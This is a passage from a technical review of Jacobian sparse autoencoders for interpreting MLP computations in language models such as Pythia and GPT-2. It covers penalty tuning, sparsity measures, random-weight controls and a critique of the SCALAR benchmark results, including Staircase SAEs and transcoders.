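To choose $\lambda$, Farnik and colleagues trained pairs with different values. For each pair, they plotted the share of Jacobian entries above 0.01 against a score for how well the language model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations. They looked for a value at which the Jacobian was much sparser than with ordinary autoencoders but the score had barely dropped. This was about $\lambda=0.5$ for layer 15 of Pythia-410m and about 1 for layer 3 of Pythia-70m. Above $\lambda=1$, reconstruction and prediction both got worse in the smaller models.

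Almost all of this damage occurred in the output autoencoder. Farnik and colleagues leave the reason to future work, but the formula for $J$ suggests one. In the output autoencoder, the penalty acts on the encoder, whose rows have no fixed length. Shrinking a row reduces the penalty but makes that latent's values too small. In the input autoencoder, the penalty acts directly only on the decoder, whose columns can change direction but not length.

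A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose a latent should take the value $t$, and its encoder row has shrunk by a factor $g$, so that it takes the value $gt$. If the Jacobian penalty for this latent is $Pg$, the total cost is

$$t^2(1-g)^2+Pg,$$

which is smallest at $g=1-P/(2t^2)$. For $P=0.8$, a latent with $t=2$ loses 10% of its value and one with $t=1$ loses 40%. Earlier autoencoders with a penalty on the latents themselves had the same problem. One could test this explanation by multiplying each output latent by a constant fitted after training. If most of the lost reconstruction quality came back, shrinkage would be the main cause.

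The score on Farnik and colleagues' trade-off curve is the average for the two autoencoders. Because the damage is uneven, this average shows only about half of the damage to the output autoencoder. It is better to plot the two scores separately before choosing $\lambda$.

Farnik and colleagues suspect that each layer needs its own value of $\lambda$, and results from a much smaller model support this. Fillingham and colleagues trained JSAEs on each MLP layer of a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters, trying zero and twelve other values of $\lambda$. They compared the values using their SCALAR score, which is lower when fewer edges are enough to preserve the model's output. The best value was 0.0012 in the second layer and 0.0033 in the third. Using 0.0033 in the second layer made the score 2.7 times as high as using 0.0012. In the first and last layers, no positive value did better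 than zero.

These values are much smaller than 0.5 or 1 because Fillingham and colleagues don't divide the penalty by $k^2$. With $k=10$, they correspond to 0.12 and 0.33 on Farnik and colleagues' scale, although the two papers may also scale the reconstruction error differently. A value of $\lambda$ from one paper is therefore only a starting point for a search.

Other penalties may cause less damage. In a forum post with training advice, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik reports that he tried about a dozen and that one called SCAD worked slightly better than the sum of absolute values. SCAD treats small entries the same way, but its slope falls to zero for large ones, so it pushes weak connections towards zero without shrinking the strong ones. The paper uses the sum of absolute values for simplicity.

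### Dead latents

Farnik and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't been among the $k$ largest in the last 10 million tokens. In Pythia-70m, dead latents became more common as the dictionary grew, especially in the output autoencoder, and less common as $k$ increased.

Only active latents appear in $J^{\text{active}}$, so a dead latent adds nothing to the Jacobian penalty, and the penalty can't revive it. The loss as Farnik and colleagues write it omits the auxiliary term that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead latents, so adding it would be a sensible first step when many latents die.

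Dead latents also inflate the number of possible connections, so any percentage of edges should count only live latents.

TopK is useful mainly because it gives every token a Jacobian block of the same size, which makes batches easy to store, but it isn't strictly necessary. With another activation function, the size would vary from token to token, and one would have to decide how strongly to penalize tokens with many active latents compared to tokens with few. However, TopK sometimes produces latents that are active on a large share of tokens.

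### Gated MLPs

The closed form covers only GPT-2-style MLPs, which most recent models no longer use. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with SwiGLU layers. *Chaos in reason* (2026) writes such a layer as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\odot u\big),\qquad g=W_{\text{gate}}x,\quad u=W_{\text{up}}x,$$

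where SiLU is another name for Swish and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The product rule then gives

$$J^{\text{active}}=W_{y,\text{active}}^{\text{enc}}W_{\text{down}}\Big[\mathrm{diag}\big(u\odot\mathrm{SiLU}'(g)\big)W_{\text{gate}}+\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\big)W_{\text{up}}\Big]W_{x,\text{active}}^{\text{dec}}.$$

This takes four matrix multiplications instead of three, so compute is not the obstacle. Farnik and colleagues also expected the extension to be fairly easy.

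The result might not be as useful, however. A commenter on the forum post pointed to evidence that transcoders work less well on gated models, and suggested that sparse mappings might also be harder for JSAEs to learn because gated layers are more flexible. Derivatives may also predict the effects of large changes less accurately in gated layers. If a neuron has $g=2$ and $u=3$, and an input latent raises both at a rate of 1, the derivative is 5.03, but lowering the latent by 1 reduces the neuron's output by only 3.82. For an ungated GELU neuron with an input of 2, the derivative predicts a drop of 1.09 and the actual drop is 1.11. A latent with a small Jacobian entry could therefore more easily have a substantial effect in a gated layer.

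### Normalization, attention and longer paths

Farnik and colleagues' graph begins after the normalization step and ends before the MLP's output rejoins the residual stream. Fillingham and colleagues extended the formula to the whole MLP block, including the skip connection. Their version requires a normalization function $h$ that acts on each coordinate separately:

$$J^{\text{active}}=W_{y,\text{active}}^{\text{enc}}\Big(I+W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\phi'(z))\,W_1\,\mathrm{diag}(h'(\hat x))\Big)W_{x,\text{active}}^{\text{dec}}.$$

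The identity matrix adds an edge between any two latents whose directions aren't perpendicular, even if the MLP does nothing. The dot product of two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions typically has a magnitude of around 0.04, and it exceeds 0.01 for about 78% of pairs. To keep the penalty low, the two dictionaries would have to share many directions or keep their directions nearly perpendicular to each other.

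In ordinary layer normalization, each output coordinate depends on all the input coordinates through the divisor. Fillingham and colleagues considered the Jacobian of this operation too large for a training loop and replaced the normalization in their toy model. They estimate that the Jacobian takes 768 MB for GPT-2 small with 1,024 tokens, although $1{,}024\times768^2$ four-byte numbers take about 2.4 GB.

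But one doesn't need to store this matrix. Let $n$ be the centred and rescaled vector, $\sigma$ the standard deviation that the layer divides by, $d$ the number of dimensions, and $\gamma$ the layer's learned scaling factors. For any direction $v$ with average coordinate $\bar v$, multiplying by the Jacobian gives (if we ignore the tiny constant that prevents division by zero)

$$J_{\text{norm}}\,v=\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\odot\Big(v-\bar v\,\mathbf 1-\frac{n^{\top}v}{d}\,n\Big).$$

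Each active decoder column therefore needs only an average and a dot product, so layer normalization seems to be a smaller obstacle than the memory estimate implies. The extra terms would still complicate the code.

Attention is much harder, because latents at one token can affect latents at every later token. A sequence of 1,024 tokens has 524,800 pairs of positions in which the target is at or after the source. With $k=32$, that makes about 537 million possible entries per sequence, compared to about one million for an MLP. The derivatives also have to account for changes in the attention weights.

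*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) cites the JSAE shortcuts as evidence that its own penalty on Jacobians would be practical for large models. Farnik and colleagues derived a closed form only for MLPs, though the paper credits them with one that covers attention. It also reports that the penalty makes training about twice as slow, but the measured factor of two compares training a pair of autoencoders with training a single one.

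Training a separate JSAE for every MLP in a model wouldn't produce a connected circuit. The output latents for one MLP describe what it adds to the residual stream, while the input latents for the next MLP describe the whole stream after further attention and normalization. Connecting them would require additional edges between the two dictionaries, and the training objective doesn't encourage those edges to be sparse.

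*Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) uses Jacobians in a way that takes less compute and avoids these architectural limits. It computes the average Jacobian from a layer of Gemma 2 2B to the final layer once, using 1,000 short prompts. It then projects the layer's activations onto the 1,536 directions, out of 2,304, that this matrix amplifies most, and trains an autoencoder on the result. Automatic differentiation differentiates through attention, gating and normalization, and the training loop contains no Jacobian. However, the projection only removes directions with a weak average effect on the output and doesn't encourage sparse connections between latents. On SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, it helped slightly when a classifier could use only a few latents to detect a concept, but not when the classifier could use more.

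## Checking what Jacobian sparse autoencoders learned

JSAE training directly rewards small Jacobian entries, so small entries are expected afterwards and do not by themselves show that the features have fewer connections or that the connections mean something. Farnik and colleagues ran several further checks for this on three small language models from the Pythia family, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

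### Counting large entries

The penalty pushes Jacobian entries towards zero without making them exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues counted the entries whose absolute value exceeded a small threshold, such as 0.01. For each token, they calculated the share of its 1,024 entries above the threshold, then averaged these shares over 10 million tokens of web text. JSAEs had far fewer large entries than ordinary autoencoders at layer 15 of Pythia-410m, layer 7 of Pythia-160m and layer 3 of Pythia-70m.

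The paper shows these shares only as bar charts, but it also gives statistics for individual pairs of latents, collected from 10,000 web documents. For each pair, Farnik and colleagues averaged the absolute value of the Jacobian entry over the tokens where both latents were active. They also computed how much the entry varied from token to token.

| JSAE | Median pair | Average pair | Average standard deviation across tokens |
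|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0133 | 0.0041 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 0.0045 | 0.0072 | 0.0021 |
| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 | 0.0009 |

The largest entries in Pythia-410m are about 0.4, nearly 600 times the median. A threshold of 0.01 is close to the median in Pythia-70m but about 15 times the median in Pythia-410m, so the shares of entries above it can't be compared between models.

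Farnik and colleagues used two measures to check how much this sparsity worsened the autoencoders' reconstructions. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstructions capture. The cross-entropy loss score compares the rise in the language model's loss when reconstructions replace the activations with the rise when zeros replace them. (Taken literally, the paper's definitions of both give the share that is lost, and the usual scores are one minus that share.) At the chosen values of $\lambda$, the loss score was only slightly worse than with ordinary autoencoders.

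When they instead used $\lambda=1$ at every layer of the models, the output autoencoder again did worse than the input autoencoder, and the middle layers generally did worse than the early and late ones. In Pythia-70m, both reconstruction and the loss score improved with more latents or a larger $k$.

The loss score can be high even when reconstructions raise the loss substantially, because it compares that increase with the much larger one caused by replacing activations with zeros. If zeros raised the loss by 2 and reconstructions raised it by 0.1, the score would be 95%, but Bushnaq and colleagues called an increase of 0.1 relatively large in their own tests.

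Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the latents match the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK autoencoder recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all of the recovered features were common ones. JSAEs use TopK, which recovered the most features, but they could still miss many rare ones, and a graph can't show the connections of a feature that has no latent.

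### Smaller entries or fewer connections

Jacobian entries can shrink without any connection disappearing. A commenter on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, the forum post that announced the method, imagined an MLP whose output shrinks by the same factor everywhere during training. Every Jacobian entry would shrink by that factor, and the count of large entries would fall, but the MLP would perform the same computation as before. For example, if the entries are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 62% of them exceed 0.01 in absolute value. Dividing them all by ten leaves fewer than one in a million above that threshold.

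The commenter suggested reporting quantities that don't depend on scale. One is the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few entries are much larger than the rest. Another is the ratio of the $L_1$ norm (the sum of absolute values) to the $L_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of squares). For $N$ entries, dividing this ratio by $\sqrt N$ gives the average absolute value divided by the root mean square. The result is 1 when all entries have the same absolute value, 0.80 for a normal distribution around zero, and close to zero when a few entries dominate.

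Calculated from the published statistics, this last measure of the pair averages is 0.67 for Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m and 0.47 for Pythia-410m. The JSAE connections are therefore more uneven than normally distributed ones would be, especially in the largest model. However, this calculation counts rare and common pairs equally, and the penalty's share of the unevenness is unknown without matching figures for ordinary autoencoders.

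Farnik and colleagues anticipated the objection for the comparison with ordinary autoencoders. They treat the Jacobian as one long vector and compute its norms

$$\lVert J\rVert_p=\Big(\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

for several values of $p$. The higher $p$ is, the more the norm depends on the largest entries, and $L_\infty$ is just the largest absolute value. To see how this separates the two explanations, take a Jacobian with one entry of 1 and a hundred entries of 0.1:

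| | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_4$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Every entry divided by 10 | 1.1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Only the small entries divided by 10 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

Shrinking a Jacobian uniformly lowers all its norms by the same factor, while making it sparser lowers $L_1$ and $L_2$ but leaves the higher norms almost unchanged. Farnik and colleagues averaged the norms over a million tokens at layer 4 of Pythia-70m and concluded that the penalty shrinks the Jacobian slightly but mostly makes it sparser. They also plotted Jacobians divided by their $L_2$ norm for layer 15 of Pythia-410m and layer 3 of Pythia-70m, and by their $L_1$ norm for Pythia-70m.

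Farnik replied to the commenter that dividing by the $L_2$ norm isn't ideal because it depends too much on the many ordinary entries and too little on the largest ones, so $L_4$ or $L_\infty$ would be more promising. But $L_\infty$ normalization divides by the largest entry, so if that entry doubles, all the other normalized entries halve and the Jacobian looks sparser. The post leaves measuring sparsity properly to future work.

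The norms answer the simple version of the objection well, at least for the one layer where Farnik and colleagues report them, because uniform shrinking can't explain why some norms fall much more than others. Uneven shrinking, the commenter's second point, is harder to rule out. Suppose we stretch all of a model's activations along the direction of one output feature and retrain the autoencoders. The feature's latent now takes larger values, so its Jacobian entries are larger too, although it depends on the same inputs as before. This changes every measure above. For example, if a diagonal Jacobian has entries 1 and 1, stretching the first output tenfold changes them to 10 and 1. The ratio of $L_1$ to $L_2$ then falls from 1.41 to 1.09, as if the connections had become sparser.

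JSAE training may itself cause uneven shrinking, since the penalty can shrink the rows of the output encoder and would reduce latents with small values by a larger fraction. If these latents also tend to have small Jacobian entries, the shrinking would lower $L_1$ by a larger factor than $L_\infty$ without removing a connection. One remedy would be to multiply each entry by the typical value of its input latent and divide it by the typical value of its output latent, so that rescaling a feature would not change the result.

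The commenter was mainly objecting to a different claim, that Jacobians are sparser in trained networks than in copies with random weights. The objection still applies to this claim, because the published norms and normalized plots only compare JSAEs with ordinary autoencoders. Farnik agreed that it would be good to report more data on this, but didn't consider the claim central to the paper. The abstract of the conference version gives the claim more weight, saying the result shows that language models learn sparse connections.

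### Large changes and joint changes

A Jacobian entry describes the effect of a very small change. To test whether it also predicts the effect of larger ones, Farnik and colleagues lowered one active input latent by 1, kept the other input latents fixed, and measured the change in one active output latent. Lowering an input latent by 1 is a large change, since the median value of an active input latent is 2.5. They did this for 10 million pairs at layer 15 of Pythia-410m. In 97.7% of the pairs, the output latent changed by almost exactly the size of the Jacobian entry.

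A similar test on 10,000 pairs at layer 3 of Pythia-70m gave 97.5%. In 2.1% of the pairs, the Jacobian entry was close to zero but the output latent changed a lot, and the remaining 0.4% were other outliers. Most of these exceptions occur because the output latent is close to a point where its value jumps, and lowering the input latent makes the output latent drop to zero. TopK is expected to produce such jumps.

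Farnik and colleagues also examined the shape of the whole function from one input latent to one output latent. They varied the input latent from 0 to 5, or to 1 above its original value if that was higher. Of 10,000 functions, 88% were linear. Another 10% resembled a JumpReLU, a function that is zero below a threshold, jumps at the threshold and is linear above it. The other 2% were neither, and most of those curved slowly. Linear functions were more common with JSAEs than with ordinary autoencoders.

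However, these are percentages of pairs, and most pairs hardly interact. If an entry is close to zero, a correct prediction is usually just that nothing will happen. In Pythia-410m, the average entry is about 0.0019, so lowering an input latent by 1 should change an output latent by about that much on average. The 2.3% of pairs where the prediction fails would have a larger total effect than the rest if their changes averaged more than about 0.08. This seems likely, since Farnik and colleagues describe the changes in the main group of exceptions as quite large. The comparison is rough because the 0.0019 average weights each pair equally, however often it occurs. Even so, the jumps could account for much of the effect of removing a latent, which would fit Li's finding that zeroing a single latent usually changes which latents are active in the next layer.

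Both tests change one latent at a time, so they can't rule out joint effects. The earlier product example, $f(a,b)=ab$, would pass the linearity test because it is linear in each input when the other is fixed, even though the effect of each input depends entirely on the other. At $a=2$ and $b=3$, lowering $a$ by 1 reduces the product by 3, and lowering $b$ by 1 reduces it by 2, as the derivatives predict. Lowering both reduces it by 4, although the separate reductions add up to 5.

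An MLP can produce such products by combining neurons. The curvature along a single input latent $j$, and the interaction between two latents $j$ and $m$, are

$$\frac{\partial^2F_i}{\partial s_j^2}=\sum_\ell a_{i\ell}\,\phi''(z_\ell)\,b_{\ell j}^2,\qquad \frac{\partial^2F_i}{\partial s_j\,\partial s_m}=\sum_\ell a_{i\ell}\,\phi''(z_\ell)\,b_{\ell j}\,b_{\ell m},$$

with the same weights $b_{\ell j}$ into neuron $\ell$ and $a_{i\ell}$ out of it as in the formula for the Jacobian. Suppose one neuron receives $s_1+s_2$ and raises the output, while another receives $s_1-s_2$ and lowers it by the same weight. If $\phi''$ is the same for both neurons, their contributions to the first sum cancel, but their contributions to the second add up. Farnik and colleagues measured the second derivative along single latents and found it to be extremely small on average. They didn't report the mixed derivative.

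Even without such cancellation, testing one latent at a time is a lenient test, because removing one latent can change a neuron's input so little that its activation function is nearly linear over that range. For example, if 32 latents each contribute 0.05 to a GELU neuron's input of 1.6, removing one lowers the neuron's output by 0.0562, and the derivative predicts 0.0561. Removing all 32 lowers the output by 1.51, but the derivative predicts 1.80.

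The pair statistics give some idea of how large joint effects are in practice. The weights $a$ and $b$ are fixed after training, so while both latents in a pair are active, the pair's entry can change between tokens only through the slopes $\phi'(z_\ell)$. A fully linear map between active latents would give each pair the same entry on every token. The average standard deviation across tokens is about 30% of the average entry size in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, and 46% in Pythia-410m. Since a latent's own value rarely affects the slope, most of this variation must come from the rest of the input. These percentages are probably too low, because at least half of the pairs occurred on six tokens or fewer, and a pair that occurs only once shows no variation.

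A sparse computation guarantees a sparse Jacobian, but Farnik and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse isn't guaranteed. Fillingham and colleagues' benchmark removes many connections at once, so it includes the joint effects that these tests leave out.

### Networks with random weights

An interpretability method should find more structure in a trained network than in one with random weights, which hasn't learned anything. Ordinary sparse autoencoders do poorly on this test by common measures. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of them. They had a language model write explanations for 100 latents from each autoencoder and tested how well the explanations predicted where the latents were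 active. In many settings, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones. The gap was wider for small models such as Pythia-70m than for the largest.

One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, since any particular word is rare, and a random network preserves much of this structure. The explanation scores also did not reflect a difference between the latents of trained and random networks. In trained networks, latents in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, while those in random networks mostly responded to one token or a few.

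Farnik, Lawson and Aitchison worked on both papers, and the JSAE paper applies the same control to connections. Farnik and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders and JSAEs on layer 15 of Pythia-410m and layer 3 of Pythia-70m, and on copies with re-initialized weights. The trained networks had a smaller share of large Jacobian entries than the random copies with both kinds of autoencoder, though the difference was fairly small with ordinary ones. The JSAE penalty also brought a much larger relative improvement in Jacobian sparsity in trained networks than in random ones. In their summary for a general audience, they make the stronger claim that in the random copies "the wiring stayed dense".

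Random weights should produce dense connections. Each Jacobian entry is a sum over the MLP's hidden neurons, of which Pythia-410m has 4,096 per layer. If the weights are unrelated to the directions of the latents, the sum has thousands of unrelated terms, so the entries should be roughly normally distributed and no small group of connections should stand out. JSAE training can adjust the directions to make the connections sparser, but random weights have little structure to exploit. Trained networks therefore plausibly really do have sparser connections.

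The published comparison can't confirm this, because both the comparison and the relative improvement depend on the scale of the entries. Suppose the entries are normally distributed with mean zero and the penalty halves them all. If their standard deviation falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the share above 0.01 in absolute value falls from 62% to 32%, or by about half. If it falls from 0.005 to 0.0025, the share falls from 4.6% to 0.006%, a factor of about 700. So if trained networks have smaller entries before the penalty is applied, the penalty could seem to help them far more even if it has the same effect on both kinds of network.

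How the weights were randomized matters too. Heap and colleagues used two main methods. One replaces each weight matrix with random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The other uses the Pythia models' weights from before training, which can have a very different overall size. Matching the mean and variance makes a simple difference in the Jacobian's scale less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the Jacobian also depends on how the layers' weights line up with each other and with the latents. The JSAE paper describes the weights only as randomly re-initialized.

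A stronger test would compute the kurtosis, or the ratio of norms, for all four combinations of weights (trained or random) and autoencoders (ordinary or Jacobian). It would also compare JSAEs that reconstruct activations equally well, because the same $\lambda$ could reduce accuracy more on one network than on the other. Language-model loss isn't a suitable measure of reconstruction quality for this comparison because, as Heap and colleagues point out, a random network predicts text very badly whether or not reconstructions replace its activations.

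### Interpretable latents and interpretable connections

Like Heap and colleagues, Farnik and colleagues scored latents with fuzzing, in which a language model uses a latent's written explanation to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a passage activate that latent. JSAE latents scored about the same as ordinary SAE latents in every layer of Pythia-70m and in all odd-numbered layers of Pythia-410m. The forum post says JSAE latents may score slightly higher, though the difference may not be statistically significant.

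Equal scores show that the penalty didn't make the latents obviously harder to explain, but they are weak evidence that the latents are the right ones. In addition to Heap and colleagues' results on random networks, Korznikov and colleagues found a similar result for partly random autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In some versions the encoder or decoder stayed fixed at its random starting values, and in another the decoder's directions could move only a limited distance from them. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Since the score barely distinguishes learned directions from random ones, it is unlikely to detect subtler differences between two kinds of trained autoencoder.

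Fuzzing also tests each latent separately, so it can't show whether the connections between latents make sense. To study those connections, Farnik and colleagues ranked pairs of latents by the average size of their Jacobian entries. They collected text for the top 32 pairs and published examples for five from Pythia-410m. In one pair, both latents respond to the first part of negative contractions, such as "didn" in "didn't" or "couldn" in "couldn't". In another, both respond to "non-" at the start of a word. The other three pairs involve the word "there", pieces of German names, and food service.

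In the contraction pair, the connection accounts for the output latent's whole value. In the example with the largest entry, about 0.40, the input latent's value is 19.4. Multiplying them gives an estimated contribution of 7.7, which is more than the output latent's value of 6.2, so other influences must lower the output.

The pair for "there" is very different, even though its entry is almost as large, at about 0.33. The input latent responds strongly to words like "may" and "would" after "there", but only weakly to "there" itself. In one passage, the input latent reaches at most 0.57, so the connection contributes no more than 0.19 to an output latent that reaches 4.7. In a passage containing "there may be", the input latent reaches 7.6 and the connection can account for about 55% of the output latent's value. A large Jacobian entry therefore means that an output latent is sensitive to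 an input latent, but the output latent may be active for other reasons.

In a sample of 10,000 tokens from Pythia-70m, Farnik and colleagues found that most correlations between the Jacobian entries and the values of the corresponding input and output latents were only around 0.1. They had expected large entries to go together with strongly active latents. Low correlations make sense if the connections are linear, because a linear connection's entry stays the same however active the input latent is. But they also mean that one can't understand a connection just by looking at the text where its entry is largest. Farnik and colleagues say the pairs of latents were generally interpretable, but they consider interpreting them properly a subtle and complex problem and leave it to future work.

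The published pairs also show little about computation. In most of them, the two latents respond to nearly the same thing, so the MLP seems to pass a feature on or strengthen it. It would be more informative to see the MLP produce something new, such as when two input latents for different concepts together activate an output latent for a third. Matching each output latent to the most similar input latent might find many of the same pairs, and one commenter on the forum post suggested this as a baseline. Another wrote that the paper would be much more compelling with a clear win on some measure of interpretability or a compelling example. Farnik completely agreed, and said the paper doesn't include more for lack of engineering time.

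Researchers could test the connections themselves using the explanations that fuzzing already produces. They would give a person or a language model the explanations of several input latents and ask which output latents should change when one of the inputs changes. If the answers were more accurate for JSAEs than for ordinary autoencoders, and more accurate than guesses based on similarity, this would be evidence that the connections, like the latents, are interpretable.

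## Comparing Jacobian methods with dictionaries built from activations

Farnik and colleagues showed that JSAE training makes most derivatives small, but they didn't test whether the language model still worked after many connections were removed at once. Fillingham and colleagues ran this kind of test with SCALAR, a benchmark that scores a pair of autoencoders by how much the model's output changes as connections between them are removed.

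### The SCALAR score

The benchmark ranks the edges between two autoencoders by integrated gradients, keeps the $n$ largest, removes the rest by edge ablation, and compares the pruned model's predictions with the original's. If $P(t)$ is the original model's probability for token $t$ and $Q(t)$ is the pruned model's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D=\sum_tP(t)\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

which is zero when the two agree. Averaging over the tokens of 50 prompts gives a curve $D(n)$. The absolute score is the area under this curve, and the relative score divides the area by the number of possible edges $N$:

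$$S_{\text{abs}}=\int_1^{n_{\max}}D(n)\,dn,\qquad S_{\text{rel}}=\frac{S_{\text{abs}}}{N}.$$

Lower scores are better. The relative score is meant to make dictionaries of different sizes comparable.

Most of the tests use the same 216,000-parameter transformer as the search for the best $\lambda$. It has a residual stream of width 64 and predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. It replaces layer normalization with DynamicTanh, which computes $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$ on each coordinate separately. Each ordinary TopK autoencoder has 512 latents, of which 10 are active, so a pair of autoencoders has $512^2=262{,}144$ possible edges.

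The area depends much more on large edge counts than on small circuits, because half of the range lies above 131,072 edges and only 0.4% of it covers circuits of up to 1,000 edges. Suppose pair A needs 1,000 edges and pair B needs 5,000, and each has a divergence of 1 below that number and 0 above it. Their scores are about 1,000 and 5,000. But if A reconstructs activations slightly worse, so that its divergence levels off at 0.02 instead of 0, its score rises by about 5,200 to 6,200, which is worse than B's. The score therefore mixes sparsity with reconstruction quality, and a small difference in reconstruction can easily outweigh a large difference in sparsity.

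### Jacobian autoencoders against TopK autoencoders

Fillingham and colleagues scored JSAEs on the four MLP layers, using the best of twelve positive values of $\lambda$ for each layer:

| MLP layer | TopK score | JSAE score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 977 | 6,860 | −602% |
| Second | 55,500 | 41,900 | 24.5% |
| Third | 157,000 | 142,000 | 9.6% |
| Fourth | 135,000 | 154,000 | −14.1% |
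| Total | 348,500 | 344,800 | 1.1% |

The total can improve despite the first layer's −602% because that layer's scores are very small. Its average divergence along the curve rises from about 0.004 to 0.026, compared with 0.6 for a TopK pair in the third layer. The gains in the middle layers slightly outweigh the losses in the outer ones.

The published aggregate of 8.54% is miscalculated, and the correct figure is 1.1%. The paper's tables list the first two layers in units of 10,000 and the last two in units of 100,000, but the aggregate adds the entries as if the units were the same. This gives ten times too much weight to the first two layers, including the second, where JSAEs did best. If the reported errors are independent, the corrected figure is uncertain by about 4 percentage points, so it can't be distinguished from zero. Choosing the best of twelve JSAEs also gives them an advantage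 over the single TopK pair.

A second version of the score separates sparsity from reconstruction by comparing the pruned model with an unpruned model that already contains both autoencoders, so the baseline includes their reconstruction error. At the same values of $\lambda$, JSAEs improved this score by 48% in the second layer and 31% in the third, but worsened it by 4% in the first and 74% in the fourth. The penalty therefore seems to make connections sparser in the middle layers, and reconstruction error hides some of the benefit.

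However, the sparsity-only score is misleading by itself. With the largest $\lambda$, it improved by 91% in the third layer while the ordinary score became 2.6 times as high. When an autoencoder pair has already spoiled the model's predictions, removing edges does little further damage.

All these JSAE scores are for the MLP alone. Fillingham and colleagues extended the Jacobian formula to the whole MLP block but report no scores for it. They couldn't train JSAEs effectively across whole transformer blocks, because the shortcut for computing the Jacobian doesn't cover attention. This limit of the training method is not evidence that attention layers lack sparse connections.

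### Sharing dictionary entries across layers

Staircase SAEs, which Fillingham and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, are designed to produce sparse connections without using derivatives. All layers share one long dictionary. The first autoencoder uses the first $n$ entries, the second uses the first $2n$, and so on, so each layer can reuse every entry available to earlier layers. Each layer has its own biases and can switch off an entry by giving it a very negative bias.

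Sharing dictionary entries between layers suits features that pass along the residual stream. Separately trained autoencoders may represent such a feature with one latent in one layer and several overlapping latents in the next, which creates extra edges. With a shared entry, the feature can keep the same latent across layers. In the toy model, about 55–75% of the active latents at a given layer came from earlier parts of the dictionary. When Fillingham and colleagues prevented later layers from updating the earlier entries, those layers mostly stopped reusing them, and the autoencoders did worse than ordinary ones.

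Staircase SAEs had better relative scores than TopK SAEs in every block, by 45–78% across MLP blocks and 53–89% across transformer blocks. The published aggregates contain the same unit error as the one for JSAEs:

| Staircase improvement over TopK | Published | With correct units |
|---|---|---|
| MLP blocks, relative | 59.67% | 51.7% |
| MLP blocks, absolute | 19.24% | 3.1% |
| Transformer blocks, relative | 63.15% | 72.0% |
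| Transformer blocks, absolute | −29.46% | −63.8% |

The absolute scores are much less favourable. Across MLP blocks, Staircase SAEs were 55% better in the first block but 2–10% worse in the other three. Across transformer blocks, they were 7% better in the first but 65%, 107% and 126% worse in the rest.

The relative gains come almost entirely from dividing the area by a larger number of possible edges. Across an MLP block, a Staircase pair has twice as many possible edges as a TopK pair, so its relative score would be 50% better even if their curves were identical. Across the four transformer blocks, it has 2, 6, 12 and 20 times as many. Fillingham and colleagues measured every curve only up to 262,144 edges, which is 5% of the Staircase pair's possible edges in the last transformer block, but the relative score divides the area by all of them. With identical curves, the Staircase pair's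 score in that block would therefore be 95% better than the TopK pair's. It was 88.8% better because the Staircase pair's curve was worse.

The results on GPT-2 small have the same problem. Staircase SAEs had 38.7% better relative scores than TopK SAEs in the three MLP blocks tested, but their absolute scores were worse in all three, and 22.6% worse overall. For this larger model, Fillingham and colleagues used only three prompts and at most a million edges, which is less than 0.2% of the possible edges between two TopK autoencoders. The average divergence over that range was 6 to 10. Replacing GPT-2's predictions with equal probabilities for all 50,257 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so the test mostly compares circuits that are too small to approximate GPT-2's predictions.

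Sharing entries didn't seem to make the latents harder to interpret. In a blinded comparison on GPT-2 small, human judges preferred the TopK feature 348 times and the Staircase feature 342 times, and had no preference 310 times.

SCALAR thus leaves open whether sparse connections require a Jacobian penalty. Staircase SAEs lowered the score for the first MLP block without one, so a penalty isn't always necessary for improvement. But the benchmark never compares staircase SAEs with JSAEs across the same part of the network. The two methods also address different connections, since sharing in staircase SAEs helps most with features that the skip connection copies, while the JSAEs cover only what the MLP computes.

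### Transcoders

A transcoder replaces an MLP with a wider one whose hidden layer is sparse:

$$\hat y=W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b)+b'.$$

Training makes $\hat y$ match the real MLP's output $y$, while a sparsity rule or penalty keeps most of the latents at zero. Unlike in a JSAE pair, the input and output stay dense, and the latents represent steps of the computation between them.

A transcoder latent indicates that the MLP does some computation related to a concept, while a JSAE edge indicates which input features an output feature was computed from. Farnik and colleagues argue that this difference makes a numerical comparison meaningless, at least until researchers develop much more general methods for scoring explanations of circuits. The number of active latents in a transcoder and the number of edges in a JSAE are indeed different quantities, and neither shows which description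 a person would understand better.

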